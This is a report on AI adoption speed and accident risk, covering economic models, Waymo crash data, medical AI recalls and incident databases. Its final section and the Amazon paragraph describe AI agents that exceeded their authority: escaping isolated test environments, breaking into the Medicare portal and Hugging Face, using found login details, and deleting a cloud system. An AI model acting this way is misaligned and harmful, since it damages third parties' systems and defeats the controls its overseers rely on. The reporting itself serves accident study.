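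The certification rules that keep machine learning from flying airliners work like such a sandbox with no end date. By Acemoglu and Lensman's reasoning, however, the case for a compulsory delay is strongest where firms bear little of the damage their failures cause. This describes hospital software suppliers better than aircraft makers, whose failures are easier to trace. Yet American regulators have been much stricter with AI in aircraft than with AI that advises doctors.

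### Learning that requires use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner learns about the danger at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, challenges this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He calls it "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where people discover harm only by using AI.

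His model has two periods. Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, and does damage of 4 per period if it turns out to be harmful. The planner puts the chance of harm at 27% and values the second period at 90% of the first. If nobody could learn anything, the expected net benefit would be 1 − 0.27 × 4 = −0.08 per period, and the planner would reject AI.

But if full use in the first period would reveal the truth, and the planner could then withdraw AI, it would be worth trying. The expected loss in the first period is 0.08. There is a 73% chance that AI proves harmless and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.66 today. Under these assumptions, full adoption is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below about 39%, compared with 25% without learning. (The formula in Gans's January 2024 draft would give 61%, but it has a minus sign where his derivation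 requires a plus.)

If the planner can't withdraw AI, a large trial is riskier because society has to live with the result. In this example, the planner does best by adopting AI at about 45% of full scale in the first period. That is still sooner than a planner who couldn't learn from the trial would adopt it.

| How the planner learns | If AI can be withdrawn | If AI can't be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
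| By using it | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if optimistic, usually faster if pessimistic |
| In the lab, as time passes | No change | Adopt more slowly if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The comparisons are with a planner who can't learn at all. An optimist is a planner who would adopt AI on present evidence. So Gans agrees that irreversibility can justify delay, but rejects the idea that delay is generally the way to learn.

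Both accounts of learning are partly right. Gans expects laboratory results to carry over when the process in the lab resembles the one outside it, as with medicines, building materials and many other physical products. It is harder to predict how people will change their behaviour. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real-world use.

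The case of the Epic sepsis model supports Gans's argument, since hospitals discovered the model's weakness only when they used it on the wards. But a more realistic test could have exposed the problem earlier, and the experiments on automation bias show that researchers can study some human reactions without putting patients at risk.

Using a technology doesn't guarantee that people learn about its harms either. Hardly any of the AI devices available to hospitals have been tested for their effect on patient outcomes, so more sales would expose more patients without producing much evidence about deaths or readmissions. In Gans's model, full adoption always reveals the harm within one period, which is too optimistic for failures that nobody records or that happen once in ten million hours.

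Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption is more realistic for a single cautious sector than for the whole economy. Operators of a nuclear plant can wait while data centre operators discover how learned controllers fail, so they gain this knowledge just by letting time pass. But part of the risk moves to the data centres, where the controllers are used first. This is a good exchange if a failure there only wastes electricity, but a worse one if the early users are hospitals with poor records of what goes wrong.

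*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) calls for more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, rather than adopting AI everywhere at once. To learn more from the same amount of use, Arnold and Toner want the government to help companies share information about accidents and near misses, as American aviation does with its incident database, with confidentiality or even compulsory reporting if necessary. In the power-plant example, plants could then learn from each other's accidents instead of each having to learn from its own.

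*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning both by waiting and by doing. Neither would be enough alone, because some side effects may appear only after many people have used a technology for a long time. In the model, a firm can scale the technology up but never down, and it may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the best guarantee against the worst case is a cap on scale that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. A firm more willing than society to take risks will stay below the cap only when caution is also good for society, so the regulator doesn't need to know what the firm knows.

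A regulator might, for example, allow 50 plants to adopt an AI controller, then use their record to decide how many more can follow in the second year. The regulator would need to know how many plants use the controller and have the power to stop others from installing it. It is easy to stop a reactor from installing a controller, but it would be very hard to stop doctors from using chatbots on their phones.

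For delay to help, it also has to give someone time to do something useful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies the development of the most advanced models, where the feared disaster is a permanent loss of control over AI. Gan distinguishes between the danger of each month a model is in use and the danger of each step to a stronger model. Slower development spreads the same steps over more months, so it increases the total danger from use and leaves the danger from the steps unchanged unless safety research improves in the meantime.

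In Gan's main scenario, a laboratory would have to make its final model 57 times less dangerous to meet a monthly limit on risk. If it put all its computing power into safety research, it could halve the danger every 2.9 months, so it would need about 17 months. The scenario relies on forecasters' judgements because nobody has measured how productive safety research is. How much a utility reduces its risk by postponing an AI project for two years also depends on what it does in that time. If it neither tests the system nor trains its staff, it may face the same risk at the end.

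### One model in many places

Arnold and Toner expect AI accidents to be more severe when many people use the same model, since a single flaw can affect them all. In one of their scenarios, a company trains its driverless taxis to brake when their vision system recognises a face near the windscreen. This works when engineers test it by stepping in front of moving taxis, so the company updates every taxi. But several cities have buses with Bruce Springsteen's face on them, and the taxis brake sharply whenever they come near one, causing thousands of collisions.

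Suppose that 1,000 plants each have a 2% chance of an accident this year. If they use unrelated systems, about 20 will have one, and seldom more than 30. If they all use the same model, and there is a 2% chance that a hidden flaw makes it fail everywhere, the expected number is still 20, but there will be no accidents in 49 years out of 50 and 1,000 in the other year. A grid can cope with 20 failures spread over a year, but not with 1,000 at once.

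The long quiet period could also mislead a regulator, who would have an 82% chance of seeing no accident in ten years and might conclude that the model was safer than the unrelated systems.

Slow adoption limits the damage if the flaw shows up while only 100 plants have the model, but not once all 1,000 have bought it. It would also help if plants used different models, or if the supplier sent each update to a few plants first and waited before sending it to the rest. The taxi company would have needed only a small trial on streets with buses. The speed of adoption therefore matters for every update as well as for the original purchase.

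Markets may not supply enough variety of designs. Gans warns that commercial pressure and researchers' desire to beat established benchmarks can concentrate work on a few designs, leaving regulators with no good alternative when a problem appears. He compares this with nuclear power, where military needs influenced the choice of reactor more than safety or efficiency did. He favours funding research on less popular designs. The drawback of variety is that engineers would have to find and fix faults in many models, each with fewer users to reveal them.

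### Complexity and tight coupling

An accident can also spread from one part of a system to another. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems make serious accidents inevitable, and therefore in a sense normal. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, applies this theory to AI. It depends on two properties:

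- **Complexity.** The parts interact in ways that operators can't fully see or understand while the system is running. When something goes wrong, they may not know which part has failed.
- **Tight coupling.** One part immediately affects the next, with "no slack or buffer or give" between them, in Perrow's words.

Arnold and Toner's missile-defence scenario has both, since a misread glare sends up interceptors before anybody can check.

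Maas thinks AI often makes both properties worse. Nobody can fully predict how a large neural network will behave, and it may act too fast for a person to stop it. Extra safety devices can help, but they also add parts that can fail silently, and operators who trust them may take more risks. Maas also doubts that operators will recognise near misses, because it is often unclear what one would look like in an AI system. If so, people will learn less from both waiting and using AI than the economic models assume.

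There are exceptions. Maas gives the example of biased software that advises on prison sentences. It can do serious harm, but courts act on its advice slowly enough for somebody to notice a pattern of errors. Organisations in health care, transport and infrastructure also share an interest in safety and, unlike rivals on a battlefield, can exchange lessons.

Perrow's theory is better for identifying dangerous arrangements than for predicting how many accidents they will cause. "Inevitable" could mean once a month or once a century, and commercial aviation, one of the theory's textbook cases, has become very safe. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) takes a more hopeful approach, drawing seven lessons for AI from system safety, a field that has worked for decades to prevent accidents in safety-critical systems run partly by software. The field treats hazards as something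 people can diagnose and eliminate, whereas under Perrow's theory some will survive every precaution.

Adopting AI can remove safeguards from a system as well as add them. In another of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, a shipping company gives its tankers a computer vision system that detects obstacles in fog, intending it as an additional safeguard. It works so well that captains sometimes do without the crew member who used to keep watch, which leaves the system as the only safeguard. One night it misses some debris, which tears open the hull.

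Stock exchanges have added circuit breakers, which pause trading between one program's mistake and the next program's reaction. A fast-adopting industry with such buffers may have more accidents than a slow-adopting one without them, but each accident is more likely to stay small.

### Old versions that stay in service

In the power-plant example, every plant was assumed to benefit as soon as engineers improve the system, but many won't. Arnold and Toner point out that even if future versions are less prone to accidents, organisations may already have installed earlier ones on a massive scale.

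Suppose instead that each plant keeps the version it bought and never updates it. If all 1,000 plants buy the first version, the rate stays at 2% and they have 200 accidents in ten years. If 100 plants buy the latest version each year and the rate for new versions falls by 20% a year, they have about 64. Even if new versions improve only through use, slow adoption results in about 92. Fast adoption also leaves the industry with 20 accidents a year after the first decade, because every plant still has the first, least safe version.

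Slow adoption is therefore most valuable for equipment that owners rarely replace, such as industrial controllers. It matters less for an online chatbot that its supplier can update overnight. But a mistake in an update can reach all users at once, as with the driverless taxis, whereas a plant that never updates its system at least avoids new faults.

Old versions also stay in use because replacing them is risky or expensive. Engineers may have built other software around a model's particular outputs, and a new model that is better on average may not work with it. A regulator may require new tests of the replacement. The law can also give companies a reason to keep the old version, as the EU's AI Act does by exempting many systems already on the market.

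Irreversibility goes further than keeping an old version, because the organisation can no longer do the work without AI. Acemoglu and Lensman treat the chance of this as fixed at 50%, but organisations can influence it. A power company can go back to running its network by hand if it practises regularly and keeps enough trained staff, but not if it sells the old control panels after a year. In Gans's terms, a company that can withdraw AI can more safely learn by using it, while one that can't should be much more careful.

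Gans adds that preparing for harm can partly replace learning about it. If a company can keep the damage small, it gains less from finding out in advance whether the damage will occur. Manual control and circuit breakers can limit damage even if nobody ever learns why a model fails.

### What late adopters inherit

A sector that waits to adopt AI may be able to buy a mature product and copy other people's precautions, but it may also have no experience with AI once it is allowed to use it.

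If the 1,000 plants all wait ten years and then adopt AI at once, the number of accidents depends on how the system improves. If it has been improving by 20% a year elsewhere, the plants have about two accidents in the first year and 11 in total, however long they run. If its improvement depends on their own experience, they have 20 in the first year and 100 in total, the same as if they had all adopted it at the start.

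How much an industry can learn from failures elsewhere depends on what went wrong. If a vision model fails in snow, its maker can fix the fault for both airports and car companies. But using a program in offices won't reveal that it ignores the wear on a particular type of turbine. Dispatchers who have never seen a model make a serious mistake may also trust it as readily as the first users did. Late adopters will therefore probably get better software than early ones, but still have to learn how it fits their own equipment and staff.

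The Pentagon's chatbot platform recently gained more than a million users within months, which suggests that late adoption can be abrupt. Millions of civilians had already tried the models, so some common faults should have been fixed by then. But civilian use can't have shown how well the models handle classified intelligence in a war.

Google, in its data centres, and Europe's aviation regulators chose a slower, staged approach, starting with AI that only assists people. The stages let an organisation gain experience while a person or an ordinary control system can still prevent the worst mistakes. They are easier to enforce where a regulator approves one use at a time, as in aviation, than where a minister can open a whole department to AI in a single day.

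## What accident records show as adoption grows

Driverless cars offer the best chance to compare the economic models with real accidents, because one large operator, Google's sister company Waymo, publishes both its mileage and its crashes. According to its safety data, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its mileage in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin had grown by 54% since the December edition of that data.

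### More crashes, but fewer per mile

Waymo's crashes in California nearly doubled from 304 in 2024 to more than 590 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). But Waymo's crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. The total rose because mileage grew faster than the rate fell.

The rate fell partly because the reporting rules changed. Until 2025, federal rules required companies to report even a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. The government then raised the property damage threshold for reporting, so some kinds of crash that counted in 2023 no longer do.

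Injury crashes are a better guide because companies had to report them throughout. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early study of 7.1 million miles that found Waymo's injury-crash rate was 80% below that of human drivers. After 271 million miles, the figure is 82%. The comparison is rough because the cities and the human benchmark changed between the two estimates, but the number of people hurt in crashes with Waymo cars has probably grown almost in proportion to mileage.

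This learning curve is much flatter than the one in the power-plant example, probably because most of the learning happened earlier. Google started the project in 2009 and didn't open a driverless service to the public until 2020, so engineers spent over a decade finding faults while a person could still take the wheel.

### How fair the comparison with human drivers is

Waymo compares its crashes with police records from the areas where it operates:

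1. It counts its own crashes from the reports it must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whoever was at fault.
2. It takes human crashes and mileage for the same counties, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.
3. It raises the human injury figure, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach the police.
4. It divides both by miles driven. The result is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for people.

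Waymo had about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Without the correction in the third step, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would still be 74%, down from 82%.

The counts must also use the same unit. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed car per 100 miles. Waymo's figures count crashed vehicles, so the human figure must too. Nationally, there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo with the lower number would make human drivers look over 40% safer than they are.

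The most useful outside check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance, so the researchers would have had to misjudge a great many cases to reverse the result.

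| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271 million | Crashes with any injury | −82% |
| Waymo | 271 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | −95% |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Police-reportable crashes | −68% |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Injury crashes | −81% |

The two sources agree closely on injuries but less on individual cities. IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where it had little mileage to analyse.

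Modern safety features seem to explain little of the difference in injury claims between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who think that a comparison with old cars and distracted drivers mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. But in a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than people in the newest vehicles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

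A more serious problem is that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. If the same were true everywhere, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes for every million miles with a passenger on board. That is still roughly 64% below the human rate, compared with 82% when empty miles are included. Empty cars also lower the injury crash rate because they have nobody inside to injure. But human taxi drivers cover many miles without passengers too, so the adjustment is too harsh where Waymo replaces taxis.

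The record is also limited to places with mild weather and to roads that Waymo has mapped. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such summaries can be public relations that plays down unusual failures and embarrassing traffic jams. And 271 million miles is a small sample for measuring deaths, because at the US rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, only about three would be expected. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, none of which appeared to be Waymo's fault.

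There is good evidence on Waymo's accident rates but almost none on its competitors'. Those companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate their rates.

### Suspensions, recalls and the pace of expansion

Waymo expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. In California it needs permits from state agencies, and cities have little say. San Diego's council recently asked the state for authority over when and how robotaxis operate there.

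A state can also stop a company from running driverless cars. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, which made her injuries worse. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

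Waymo's recalls have been much less drastic, because the company can fix its cars with software updates. It recalled about 1,200 cars in May 2025 after some hit gates and chains at low speed, and about 3,000 that December after some drove past stopped school buses. Austin's school district reported more school bus violations after Waymo had updated the software, which suggests that such fixes can fall short.

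In May 2026 Waymo took its cars off freeways in several cities to improve how they handle construction sites. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, NHTSA had no record of a freeway-construction incident involving a Waymo car in Phoenix. The company could act before anybody was hurt because it owns the cars, records what they do and can withdraw them from one kind of road. A hospital that bought a diagnostic model from a supplier usually has none of these advantages.

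### Recalls of medical AI

The FDA has no equivalent of mileage for medical AI, because it doesn't count how many patients each device has assessed.

The most thorough study of recalls is *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in JAMA Health Forum in 2025. It covers 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024, and reports 182 recalls involving 60 of them. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 recalls, and delays or loss of function for another 44. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had never been through a clinical trial.

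A recall here often means a software correction, and the device stays in use. The share of devices recalled, now 6%, will probably rise even if devices don't get worse, because most are only a few years old and their faults have had little time to appear. The early recalls are more informative than that figure because they suggest that many problems could have been found before sale. This supports the argument that hospitals are doing some of the testing that the FDA doesn't require.

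Reports of injuries and malfunctions are much less informative. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions they learn of, usually within 30 days, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and patients. The FDA receives over two million device reports a year, but Babic and colleagues, in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, could link only 943 reports to the AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023, and a handful of products accounted for nearly all of them.

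Many of the reports that do arrive are too vague to use. Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 of them for the same journal in 2024. AI may have played a part in 108, but another 148 lacked enough detail to tell.

A more serious problem is that an AI error often doesn't look like a malfunction. Suppose a program detects 90% of strokes, as its manufacturer promised. Out of 1,000 patients with strokes it will miss 100, and nobody has an obvious reason to report any of them, since the program is working as advertised. The manufacturer may never hear of them. So the reporting system is much better at catching crashes, freezes and broken hardware than the wrong answers that distinguish AI from other equipment.

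The TruDi Navigation System, which guides surgeons' instruments inside the sinuses, shows how hard the reports are to interpret. Its manufacturer added AI in 2021. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries before the change and at least 100 after it, with at least ten patients injured. The current owner says there is no credible evidence of a link with the AI. Nobody outside the company can say how much more often surgeons used the device in the later period, so the twelvefold rise in reports doesn't establish that the risk rose.

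### What incident databases count

Two public databases are meant to cover AI failures in every sector. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether AI was sufficiently involved. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs the other, which is automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Software then sorts events into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it could occur.

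| Period | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Each year before 2022 | Under 100 | – |
| 2024 | 233 | – |
| 2025 | 362 | – |
| January 2026 | – | 435, the highest month |

These numbers come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which notes that the AI Incident Database is skewed towards English-language media and conspicuous events. By September 2026, the OECD's monitor listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards.

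Most events in the databases aren't accidents in the sense used here. Almost 300 of the about 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database in October 2025 involved deepfakes, which people usually make on purpose. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts events into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyber attacks. These themes also mix misuse with accidents, and they don't correspond to industries.

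The OECD does attach industry labels to each entry, but they need careful reading. Seventeen consecutive entries in OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, dated 12 to 14 September 2026, make a small but instructive sample. Seven carried the label "Government, security, and defence":

- Three were warnings or proposals, with no harm yet, such as a speech by China's minister of state security.
- Two were deliberate attacks in the war between Russia and Ukraine.
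- One concerned AI-enabled cyber attacks and AI systems that had escaped their controls.
- One concerned researchers who showed that AI could exploit a flaw in Georgia's voting equipment.

None of the 17 entries was a malfunction of an armed force's own AI. Five were about media and social platforms, and none was labelled as banking, energy, water or health care. Finance and health care both use AI more than the average industry, so the sample doesn't follow adoption. Transport, by contrast, ranks near the bottom of the adoption surveys, but self-driving cars account for about one in 16 entries in the AI Incident Database. A car that stops in an intersection is easier to notice and film than a bad credit decision.

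### Why press reports can't give an accident rate

The number of entries in an incident database depends on how often AI fails, how much people use it and how readily journalists report its failures, and the count alone can't separate the three. Entries in the AI Incident Database rose by 55% in 2025, while the share of American firms using AI rose by 68% in the year to September under the old Census question. The slower growth in entries doesn't show that AI became safer, because the first figure counts news from many countries and the second counts firms in the United States, including those that barely use AI.

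*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared press-based counts with a better record, California's official reports on self-driving car tests. The state requires companies to report every collision within ten days and their mileage once a year. Entries in the press-based database hardly rose and fell with the official reports. Over 85 months the correlation was 0.12, and it stayed weak after the researchers allowed for delays of up to six months. When they used each series to classify the current state of the risk, for example as expanding or under control, the two agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

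Monthly incidents were flat between late 2020 and late 2024, but mileage records suggest that incidents per mile declined as the fleets grew. This decline was not statistically significant because the database had so few entries.

Counts based on press reports can also include events that never happened. In 2023, news outlets around the world reported that an AI drone had killed its operator in a US Air Force simulation. The colonel who told the story then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

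Accident records probably omit real AI failures in defence and infrastructure more often than they include false ones. Armies classify such failures, and utilities may treat them as commercial secrets or as information useful to hackers. Failures can also go unrecorded without anyone hiding them. For example, an engineer who investigates a power cut may record a storm as the cause without asking whether the operator had relied on a bad AI forecast.

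### Documented accidents in sensitive sectors

Very few publicly known investigations have shown that AI caused an accident in military operations, power, water or finance. In the most likely cases, AI's role is less clear than it appears from the headlines.

**Military operations.** On 28 February 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 100 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry blamed outdated target data. American forces were using Maven, an AI system, heavily in that campaign, but the reports did not establish whether it had passed on the old data or could have caught the mistake. If Maven did pass on the data, the case would resemble the failures of human review described earlier.

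In a US Navy test off California in 2025, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it. In an earlier test, a drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, and the support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed the accidents to a combination of software failures and human error, though it isn't clear that a learned model was at fault.

No public investigation seems to have found that AI caused a blackout. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, investigators pointed to cascading excess voltage and poor voltage control. AI had at most an indirect role in a smaller event in Virginia in July 2024, when a power line fault led conventional protection equipment to switch data centres to backup power. No AI system failed, but demand on the grid dropped by about 1,500 megawatts at once, and grid operators had to deal with the surplus.

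**Water.** There seems to be no confirmed case of AI making water unsafe or interrupting its supply. Known uses are mostly advisory, such as finding blocked sewers. If AI missed a blockage, the resulting flood would look like an ordinary one.

Digit, an American savings app, used an algorithm to decide how much money to move out of customers' current accounts. It sometimes moved too much and left them with overdraft fees. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined the company $2.7 million and ordered it to compensate customers. The software clearly caused the harm, but the regulator did not establish whether it learned from data. The Flash Crash, the most famous accident with financial software, involved a fixed rule rather than one learned from data.

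**Computing services.** In December 2025 one of Amazon's cloud services went down in part of China for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let an AI coding agent make changes, and that the agent had decided to delete and rebuild the system it was working on. Amazon blamed the engineers for giving the agent too much access and called the involvement of AI a coincidence. Both accounts can be true. AI was at least a contributor because the agent took the harmful action, but ordinary limits on its access would have prevented that action.

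This short list is more reassuring where AI is heavily used and outsiders can see its failures. AI hardly ever controls reactors or the central control rooms of grids, so the lack of accidents there is almost no evidence of how safe it would be. In fraud detection, AI has been used on an enormous scale for decades, and customers notice its many small errors. Military targeting is the most worrying case, because use is heavy and outsiders can't see the failures. American forces hit 13,000 targets with Maven's help in 38 days. If 1% of those targets had been wrong because of the system, there would have been 130 such errors, and public databases might not show any of them.

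### Duties to report incidents

Better records depend mostly on law, since few organisations will publish their failures voluntarily. Several duties are already in force:

| Who must report | What they must report | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of automated cars in the United States | Crashes that meet NHTSA's thresholds | No duty to report mileage to NHTSA |
| Makers of medical devices in the United States | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | Wrong answers often go unnoticed |
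| Developers of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, since August 2025 | Serious incidents | Covers the developer, not a utility or hospital that uses the model |
| Developers of the largest models in California, since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Limited mainly to catastrophic risks |
| Financial firms in the EU, since January 2025 | Major computer incidents | Not designed to identify AI as the cause |

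Electricity companies in the United States must also report large disturbances to the government, in some cases within an hour. This requirement depends on the size of the disturbance, regardless of what software was involved. Investigators could probably learn a lot if the reporting forms included two more questions: whether AI had recommended or taken any action beforehand, and whether anybody had relied on an AI forecast.

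The EU's broader duty for high-risk AI would cover operators of power, gas and water systems, but it won't apply before December 2027. The AI Act does not cover military AI. The American armed forces investigate their own accidents, but they keep much of what witnesses tell safety investigators confidential so that people will speak freely. This confidentiality may help them prevent accidents, but it leaves outsiders unable to calculate an accident rate.

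Even complete accident reports can't give an accident rate without a measure of how much a system was used. California's rules are unusual in requiring companies that test self-driving cars to report the miles driven. The equivalent would be patients assessed for a diagnostic model, hours of operation for a pump controller and recommendations reviewed for a targeting system. Operators could often get these numbers from their logs, so collecting them should be much easier than finding every error.

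## AI agents that reached sensitive systems from outside

An organisation that refuses to use AI can still suffer an AI accident if somebody else's AI gets into its computers. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta repeatedly entered or tried to enter systems whose owners had not deployed the agents, usually because a test or research task went wrong. The developers didn't intend the intrusions, so they count as accidents rather than misuse.

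One of the owners, Hugging Face, is an AI company. But the owners' use of AI seems to have played no part in what happened, so giving it up would not have protected them.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament.

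The agent saw unpublished aggregate statistics and internal file names, and left a small test file on the server. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the portal held no private data about individuals. The harm was therefore small compared with what human hackers have done. For example, a 2022 attack on the insurer Medibank exposed the personal and health claims data of about 9.7 million people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

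The delay was more serious. Information Age's dates divide it into three parts:

| What happened | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the break-in | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia, which runs Medicare, had the warning but the prime minister's office did not | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI says it spent the 29 days validating and investigating the facts. It then emailed Services Australia's mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message about 36 hours later. But more than half of the delay came before OpenAI discovered the break-in during a review of billions of old test and training runs. Services Australia's own monitoring had also missed it. A duty to report incidents quickly would have shortened only the time after OpenAI's discovery.

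The Australian government ordered departments to check their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). In November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that it has not published in full. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise developers for not reporting incidents rapidly. It also describes a possible offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. These plans are not yet law. The review only advises the government to "consider" compulsory reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

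Whether the agent broke any current law hasn't been established. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* claims that it didn't, but also reports that the federal police hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### US government websites

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used several American government websites in ways it had not intended. They copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. One agent used login details it had found online to obtain data from the Census Bureau. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*, OpenAI admitted that the agent should not have done so but said the data were not sensitive.

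Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found that an agent that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases, according to WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026).

OpenAI notified the agencies only in the weeks before its announcement, although the activity dated from the summer. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted some disclosures had been slower than he wanted and said the company was dealing with the most severe incidents first. The SEC said it knew of no access to non-public information, and the Commerce Department said the same of the Census data.

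Transluce also saw suspicious agent activity involving websites of the Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but couldn't establish whose agents they were. This is the closest any of these cases came to the armed forces, but a Navy website is very different from a classified network. Agents that leave no clear trace of their owner are also a problem for accident records, because an organisation that suffers an intrusion may not know whom to ask, or even that AI was responsible.

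### Break-ins during security tests

The worst incident so far, in Altman's judgment, was the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when they escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. As many as 700 agents took part, according to The Irish Times' *Report finds 700 ‘rogue’ OpenAI agents worked together on hack* (2026). A commentary in SC Media reports that the agents took 17,600 actions over about four and a half days and also got into accounts on four other services.

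OpenAI didn't warn Hugging Face, because it didn't yet know what its agents had done. Hugging Face noticed the attack, reported it to the police and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, according to its technical report. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose its role. Alabama's attorney general called the incident an "AI lab leak".

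The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test sessions, and it found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them connected. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents dated back to April and that Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, so some of the organisations may have waited more than three months for an explanation.

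Trowers & Hamlins says that the same contractor, Irregular, ran tests for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and that models from all three reached the internet when they should have been offline. In a similar accident in May, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a security test, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian report.

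Accidents have continued since then, and not only at the big developers. On 25 October, ARTEX, an AI security tool that an independent researcher was testing, got into the systems of WorkOS, an American company that supplies login software to other businesses. It took customers' names, contact details and parts of their conversations with sales and support staff. WorkOS discovered the intrusion five days later, when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a system. The researcher then came forward and said he had deleted the data. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that WorkOS and an outside investigator confirmed that his tool was responsible.

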